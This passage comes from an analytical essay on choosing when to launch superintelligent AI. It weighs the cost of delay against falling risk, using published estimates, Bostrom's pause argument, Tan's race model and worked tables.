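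Failures in weaker systems or in simulations can stand in for the missing data, but experience with software suggests they can mislead in two ways. The defects that Tandem's customers found tended to appear only under conditions that testers could hardly reproduce, such as a very large system running for months. A dangerous technology might likewise fail only at full scale. Repeating the same tests also finds fewer and fewer defects, because programmers have already fixed the ones those tests can catch. So when test failures become rare, the system may still be unsafe.

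Progress in safety research has no accepted unit either. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* notes that nobody has measured how much danger a month of it removes. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in 2026 that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan sees this as a reason for optimism but points out that it doesn't give regulators a number they could use.

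### Published judgments

Without data, planners have to rely on judgment, and few people have published judgments of how the risk changes with the length of a delay. Two can be turned into a proportional gain: McAleese's estimate that the risk falls by a point a year, and the AI Futures Project's figures of 75% and 40%, combined with Gan's 12-month pause. The last two rows of the table apply the same pause to the lower starting risks that Gan cites.

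| Judgment | Chance of success without the extra year | Chance of success with it | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese, 2022 | 50% | 51% | 2% |
| AI Futures Project's 75% risk, with Gan's pause | 25% | 60% | 88% |
| 25% risk, with Gan's pause | 75% | 90% | 18% |
| 5% risk, with Gan's pause | 95% | 98% | 3% |

Gains are given as continuous rates so that they can be compared with D. On McAleese's figures, a planner who counts only humanity's survival and has a D of 0.1% should wait, while one who counts existing lives and has a D of 2.5% should go ahead. On the AI Futures Project's figures, both should wait, as should a planner with a D of 5.5%. If the starting risk is 5%, waiting the year is worthwhile at a D of 2.5% but not at 5.5%.

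McAleese considered the estimates good enough if they were within a factor of ten, because the dangers being compared differ by much more than that. An error of that size would not change the advice for the survival planner, since a tenth of the estimated 2% gain would still be twice a D of 0.1%. For a planner with a D of 2.5%, however, a true gain of 20% instead of 2% would reverse the advice.

The required precision also depends on the starting risk. If that risk is 75%, a 12-month pause is worthwhile at a D of 2.5% even when safety research is only 4% as productive as Gan's fit implies. If the risk is 5%, research must be at least two-thirds as productive as the fit implies. A planner who is sure that the risk is high can therefore decide to wait while knowing almost nothing about how fast research will go, but the best length of the wait still depends on that speed.

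The 2% and 88% estimates could both be right. McAleese was describing an ordinary year of research in 2022, while the AI Futures Project was describing a year when AI systems can already automate much of the work. If they are both right, progress is slow now and fast later, so the 2% estimate isn't enough to decide whether to make the transition now.

Other statements can't be converted into a curve. Rodriguez and Cox summarise a 2026 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who thinks researchers can probably solve the problem of making advanced AI pursue the intended goals, but not in three months and probably not in time. His view counts against a very fast fall in risk, but it fits both a steady fall over several years and a long flat stretch followed by a breakthrough. These two curves can call for different transition dates. Forecasters would help planners more by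 estimating the risk after several delays, such as zero, one, three and ten years, and stating how much research they assume in each case.

### Averaging over curves

A planner with several candidate curves should average the success probabilities at each date, weighted by how likely each curve is to be right:

s(t) = p₁s₁(t) + p₂s₂(t) + …

The planner can then look for the best date on the average curve, because there will be only one transition and the curve gives its chance of success at each date. Averaging the best dates of the separate curves instead can give a date that is bad on all of them.

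Suppose the transition will succeed if and only if a certain method is ready. The method will be ready around year 2 or around year 20, with equal odds. Each possibility is a logistic curve with a width of 0.5 years, D is 2.5%, and the planner doesn't know which curve is right. Both curves are log-concave, so each has a single best date, year 4.2 for the first and year 22.2 for the second. But the average of the two curves has two local optima.

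| Date | Chance of success | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Year 4.2, the earlier local optimum | 49% | 0.44 |
| Year 13.2, the average of the two best dates | 50% | 0.36 |
| Year 21.8, the later local optimum | 99% | 0.57 |

The planner should wait until almost year 22. If D were above about 3.9%, year 4 would be better. Year 13 is never best, because waiting nine years past year 4 adds almost no safety. If the planner could tell by year 4 whether the method was ready, the value would rise to about 0.73, because the planner would wait longer only when necessary.

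Averaging the yearly gains is also a mistake. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of success at 90%, growing by a proportional 1% a year, and another puts it at 10%, growing by 50%. The plain average of the gains is 25.5%, but the average chance of success rises from 50% to 52.95%, a gain of 5.9%. The pessimist's large gain gets less weight because it applies to a small probability.

The same method can combine the last three rows of the table of published judgments. If a planner gives equal weight to full-speed risks of 75%, 25% and 5%, the average chance of success is 65% without Gan's pause and about 83% with it, a gain of roughly 24% a year. Most of the improvement comes from the 75% case. Anyone who gives that case substantial weight will favour the pause, unless they doubt that research would be nearly as productive as Gan's fit implies.

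### Calendar time and work done

Risk-reduction curves often have time on the horizontal axis, but the reduction comes from the work done in that time. The yearly reduction is the reduction per unit of work multiplied by the amount of work done that year, and a planner should estimate the two separately.

For Tandem's fourth release, Wood fitted the curve once to hours of testing and once to calendar weeks. With hours, the predicted total in weeks 15 to 19 stayed between 48 and 52, and the true figure was 51. With calendar weeks, the fitting procedure gave no answer until week 15, when it predicted 457. Its predictions in the next four weeks were 178, 125, 101 and 85. Calendar time had kept passing while major defects or schedule conflicts held up the tests.

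Uneven work can also change the apparent shape of the curve. According to *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009), S-shaped growth generally appears when engineers measure progress in calendar time. A slow start may therefore mean only that people did little work at first. A planner who mistakes it for a property of the problem might wait for a speed-up that depends on hiring more people.

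Delay reduces the risk only if preparation continues. In the earlier example with a starting risk of 50%, a yearly fall of 10% and a D of 2.5%, halving the speed of work raises the risk at the best date from 20% to 33%. At a quarter of full speed, the planner should go now. If work goes at full speed but funding will run out after three years, the planner should go in year 3 at a risk of 37%, because each later year would lose 2.5% without reducing the risk.

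Money and headcount are imperfect measures of work. McAleese warns that output per researcher may fall as the field grows, so doubling the staff may not double the pace. Some research also needs systems that resemble the final one, which would be unavailable if a delay froze development. An estimate made while the technology was advancing may therefore overstate progress during a pause, even if every researcher keeps working.

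## Checking a recommended date

Someone who receives a recommended date usually can't redo the analysis behind it, but can still check it. The checks work best in this order, because a problem found early can make later checks pointless.

1. Ask whose losses the cost of waiting, D, measures. On the same curve, a D based on the deaths of people now alive gave a wait of nine years, and a D based on humanity's survival gave 39.
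2. Check that the adviser compared D with the proportional gain in success, s′(t)/s(t). An adviser who used the percentage fall in the risk will wait too long if the risk is already low.
3. Compare the value at every date where the gain equals D, and also the values of going now and never going.
4. Ask what evidence supports the shape of the curve around the proposed date. If the date falls exactly where the adviser assumed a change of speed, that assumption has largely determined the answer.

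A first test of a recommended date needs only a few numbers. Suppose an adviser recommends going in five years. The risk is 35% now, will be 25% then, and will fall two more points the year after, and D is 2.5%. Waiting through that sixth year would bring a proportional gain of about 2.6% in the chance of success, which is close to D, so the date is roughly right. But waiting five years raises the value only from 0.65 to 0.66, so the case against going now is weak.

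### Moving quickly, then pausing briefly

Bostrom's practical conclusion from his models is to move quickly to the capability for superintelligence and then pause briefly before deploying it. He adds that the analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy, and he warns in the introduction to the online version that other important factors would affect which timeline is best overall.

The advice counts only people now alive, which is the main objection of Häggström and others. The death rate of people now alive and a 3% discount rate together give a D of 5.5% a year.

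The calculation passes the second and third checks. Bostrom's method finds the date with the highest expected value directly, which leaves no room to confuse the two rates. After the system arrives, progress only slows, so there is a single best pause. Never launching would be better only if the risk were above about 60%, and none of the recommended pauses ends with a risk above about 40%.

The evidence for the curve is the weak point, because the speeds are assumptions. The table varies D and keeps the curve fixed to show how much of the advice depends on them. It assumes that the system arrives now with a risk of 50%, that the slow phase after the burst cuts the risk by 5% a year, and that the waiting years have no value.

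| D per year | Best pause | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 78 years | 5% |
| 1% | 6.3 years | 20% |
| 2.5% | 1.3 years | 26% |
| 5.5% | 1.3 years | 26% |
| 10% | 1.3 years | 26% |

On this curve, the proportional gain drops from 10% a year to 1.8% at 1.3 years, so every D between those figures gives a pause of 1.3 years. The pause is short because of the losses from waiting. With the same curve, a planner who counts only humanity's survival would pause for most of a century.

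The advice to hurry depends on both the burst of progress after the system arrives and a high D. If D is 0.1%, a year of ordinary progress before the system exists is still worth having, so a planner who could spend up to 20 years on that phase would spend all 20.

The length of the burst affects the best pause more than its speed does. With Bostrom's values, but without risk aversion, the best pause is still 1.3 years if the risk falls by only 7% a year in the second part of the burst, instead of 25%. If that part lasts a year longer, the best pause is a year longer. Someone checking the advice should therefore ask how long researchers would keep making unusually fast progress with a real system.

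### The cost of a mistimed date

Many disputes about dates matter less than they seem to, because the value changes little near the best date. For a risk that falls exponentially to zero, the slope of the proportional gain at the best date is −D(k + D). Missing that date by x years therefore loses a share of the value of about

D(k + D)x²/2

The loss grows roughly with the square of the error in the date. With a k of 10% and a D of 2.5%, an error of one year reduces the value by about 0.2%, and an error of two and a half years reduces it by about 1%. With the same k and a D of 0.1%, an error of about 14 years reduces it by 1%.

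The formula treats early and late errors alike, but on an exponential curve an early launch loses more than an equally late one. The exact share that remains after an error of x years, with x negative for an early launch, is

e^(−Dx)(1 + (D/k)(1 − e^(−kx)))

The next table compares this curve, starting from a risk of 50%, with the earlier S-shaped example, in which the risk falls from 50% to 5% around year 15. D is 2.5% for both. The losses are in percentage points of the value of an immediate, certain success.

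| Error | Exponential curve, best date year 9.2 | S-shaped curve, best date year 18.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years early | 3.2 | 12.7 |
| 2 years early | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 2 years late | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 years late | 2.0 | 4.7 |

On the S-shaped curve, going five years early means going before most of the improvement has happened. The same is true of fast exponential progress. If k is 100% a year, going two years early loses 12% of the value and going two years late loses 3%. A planner unsure of the date should therefore lean towards the later end of the range.

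Two advisers who disagree can safely choose a date halfway between their recommendations on the exponential curve. Near the switching point of the S-shaped curve, however, a date halfway between the two candidates loses about a quarter of the value, so the advisers should choose one of the candidates instead.

### Repeated postponement

A flat peak also makes it easy to put off the transition forever. Waiting one more day loses almost nothing on the best date, and at most D/365 of the value on any later day (0.007% when D is 2.5%). If a chooser's reluctance to go today rather than tomorrow is worth even 0.01% of the value, waiting another day always looks better. In the exponential example, 30 years of these delays lose 41% of the value.

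This is the problem of a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each decision to wait looks reasonable if the chooser expects to go tomorrow, but if they will feel the same way tomorrow, waiting today means never going.

The other mechanism Bostrom describes is a succession of young, healthy officials, who can also put off the transition for too long. Suppose the death rate is 2.5% a year for the population but only 0.2% for whoever is in charge. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, successive officials would wait 32 years, until the risk reached 2%. That date is worth 0.44 to the population, compared with 0.64 for its best date and 0.50 for an immediate transition.

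Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless postponement when several actors could launch. He worries more about postponement by a single dominant actor, or by an international body with broad discretion over the date.

A planner can guard against postponement by announcing in advance the level of risk at which the transition will go ahead, instead of a date. If research goes slowly and the risk is still above that level, a later date is justified. If the risk reaches that level and the people in charge then set a lower one, they should have to show that D or the speed of progress has changed.

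### Choosers with different costs of waiting

The best date for a whole population may suit few of its members. With the same risk and speed of progress, a person with a 10% yearly chance of dying should want to launch now, while a person with a 0.5% chance should want to wait 23 years. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose.

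Giving extra weight to the worst off would make Bostrom's best dates earlier. But if a life is complete at about 70 and later years add little, the young would have the most to lose from a failed launch, and the best date would be much later. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that people value old age less mainly when it brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove.

Governments also differ from humanity as a whole in how much risk they accept. In the earlier example, a yearly danger of 1% led the government to accept a risk of about 9%, compared with about 1% for humanity. This difference creates *risk compensation*, in which people respond to greater safety by taking more risk.

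Suppose the risk is 30%, the government alone decides, and researchers publish a technique that halves the risk. The government still launches when the risk falls to 9%, but does so about seven years sooner. The only benefit is that humanity avoids those years of background danger, which is worth 0.7% of the value, because the risk at launch is the same. A technique that doubles the speed of later safety research instead lowers the risk at which the government should launch to 4.8%, because waiting then reduces the risk faster.

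Sharing a technique can also make the outcome worse if an international agreement would otherwise have delayed the launch until the risk was 1%. In the earlier case, where the technique halves a risk of 12% and the government launches immediately, publishing it is better for humanity only if the chance of such an agreement is below about 57%.

### Races and shared catastrophe

A rival can raise the cost of waiting far more than any natural danger. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two equal competitors, each of which can be the first to deploy a technology that might ruin both. Let B be the value of the prize, a the share of it that goes to the second mover, C the cost of a catastrophe to each side, and I the leader's investment. The expected payoffs are:

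- Leader: (1 − a)sB − rC − I
- Follower: asB − rC

Being first is better than being second if the leader's payoff is larger. The term rC appears in both payoffs, so it cancels, which leaves

B > I/((1 − 2a)s)

The size of the catastrophe affects whether launching is worthwhile, but not this comparison. For the leader, a launch has a positive expected value only if B is greater than (I + rC)/((1 − a)s). When the prize lies between these two thresholds, each side prefers to launch before the other even though it expects to lose by launching. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

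The next table shows the thresholds for a risk of 20%, an investment of 1 and a second mover who gets nothing.

| Cost of catastrophe to each side | Being first beats being second if the prize exceeds | The leader expects to gain if the prize exceeds | The two sides together expect to gain if the prize exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.25 | 26 | 51 |
| 200 | 1.25 | 51 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 251 | 501 |

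A worse catastrophe widens the range. It can even speed up the race if each side trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose one competitor thinks its own launch would succeed 80% of the time and its rival's 75%. If a catastrophe is a loss of 100, launching first cuts this competitor's expected loss from 25 to 20, so it would launch before its rival even if the prize were worthless.

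These results depend on strong assumptions. They assume that both sides lose equally in a catastrophe and that the winner takes nearly everything. They also assume that the race is already under way, so if one side doesn't launch, its rival launches at the same moment with the same chance of success. Neither side can choose to have both wait while the risk falls.

Tan contrasts this with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose whether to race at all. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. So Tan's result doesn't rule out that fear of catastrophe could prevent a race from starting.

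Tan leaves the best date for later research. Tan's benchmark for society is the point at which a launch has a positive expected value for both sides together, which can come long before the best date. If the prize and the cost of catastrophe are both 100, a launch meets this benchmark at any risk below 33%. But if the risk falls by 10% a year and D is 2.5%, a planner for both sides should wait until the risk reaches 6.6%.

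The effect of a rival also fits into the timing rule. Suppose the rival launches at a rate of λ per year and would succeed with probability s_R. For a developer who wants a good outcome, whoever achieves it, the best date satisfies

s′(t)/s(t) = D + λ(1 − s_R/s(t))

If the developer gets nothing when the rival wins, all of λ counts. The table assumes that k is 10%, D is 2.5% and λ is 20% a year.

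| Developer's view of the rival | Effective cost of waiting | Risk at which to launch |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to succeed, and either winner will do | 2.5% | 20% |
| Half as likely to succeed, and either winner will do | 12.5% | 56% |
| A win for the rival is worth nothing | 22.5% | 69% |

Two developers who each believe the other is half as safe would both accept a 56% risk. So when a developer recommends an early date because of a rival, a reviewer should ask for evidence about the rival's speed and safety, and check whether the rival is making the same argument.

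Tan argues that voluntary pauses are unlikely to stop the race because they don't change the payoffs. One alternative is to make the leader post a bond that it forfeits if it deploys without safety certification. To match society's interest, the bond would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe to each side, which Tan admits nobody could pay if the catastrophe were global ruin. The other alternative is to share the prize. In the first row of the table of thresholds, the second mover would need about 49% of it. Tan also warns that monitoring, which would calm the race while both sides were far from deployment, could set off a sprint near the end.

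### When a pause misses the date

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Most of them change a quantity in the timing rule:

| What goes wrong | Effect on the timing problem |
|---|---|
| New rules add paperwork but no safety | The risk stays the same while the cost of waiting continues |
| Work moves to secret projects or less careful countries | The risk may be higher after the pause than before it |
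| Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI advances explosively afterwards | The risk after the pause is higher |
| People remain exposed to existing AI systems and other dangers | The background hazard is higher |
| The pause comes too early, and people refuse a later one | The best date is no longer available |
| A temporary pause becomes permanent | The planned date turns into "never" |

Other items on the list are harms in themselves, such as a recession, political violence or a powerful enforcement system that leads towards totalitarian rule. Bostrom also mentions possible benefits, such as more money for safety research even if the campaign fails.

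These objections concern the means of delay. They don't refute the condition for the best date, which assumes that the planner can control the date and that preparation continues. A planner could accept every objection and still think that an ideal pause would last 1.3 years. But if the only pauses available are flawed, the planner should estimate a separate curve and hazard for each real policy, then compare each policy's best result with the result of going now.

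For example, suppose a pause might become permanent. With a 50% risk at the system's arrival, and Bostrom's values without risk aversion, launching at once is worth 32.6 discounted years of life at today's quality. A 1.3-year pause that ends on time is worth 46.0, and never launching is worth 18.2. The pause is worth attempting if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 48%. A 3.6-month pause that ends on time is worth 42.0. If the shorter pause were certain to end on time, it would be better whenever the longer one had more than about a 14% chance of becoming permanent.

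The chance that a pause becomes permanent depends on how it comes about. Bostrom thinks a moratorium that officials adopt for technical reasons is less likely to last too long than one that follows a mass movement against AI. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, neither could pause alone without falling behind. He suggests they might still agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.
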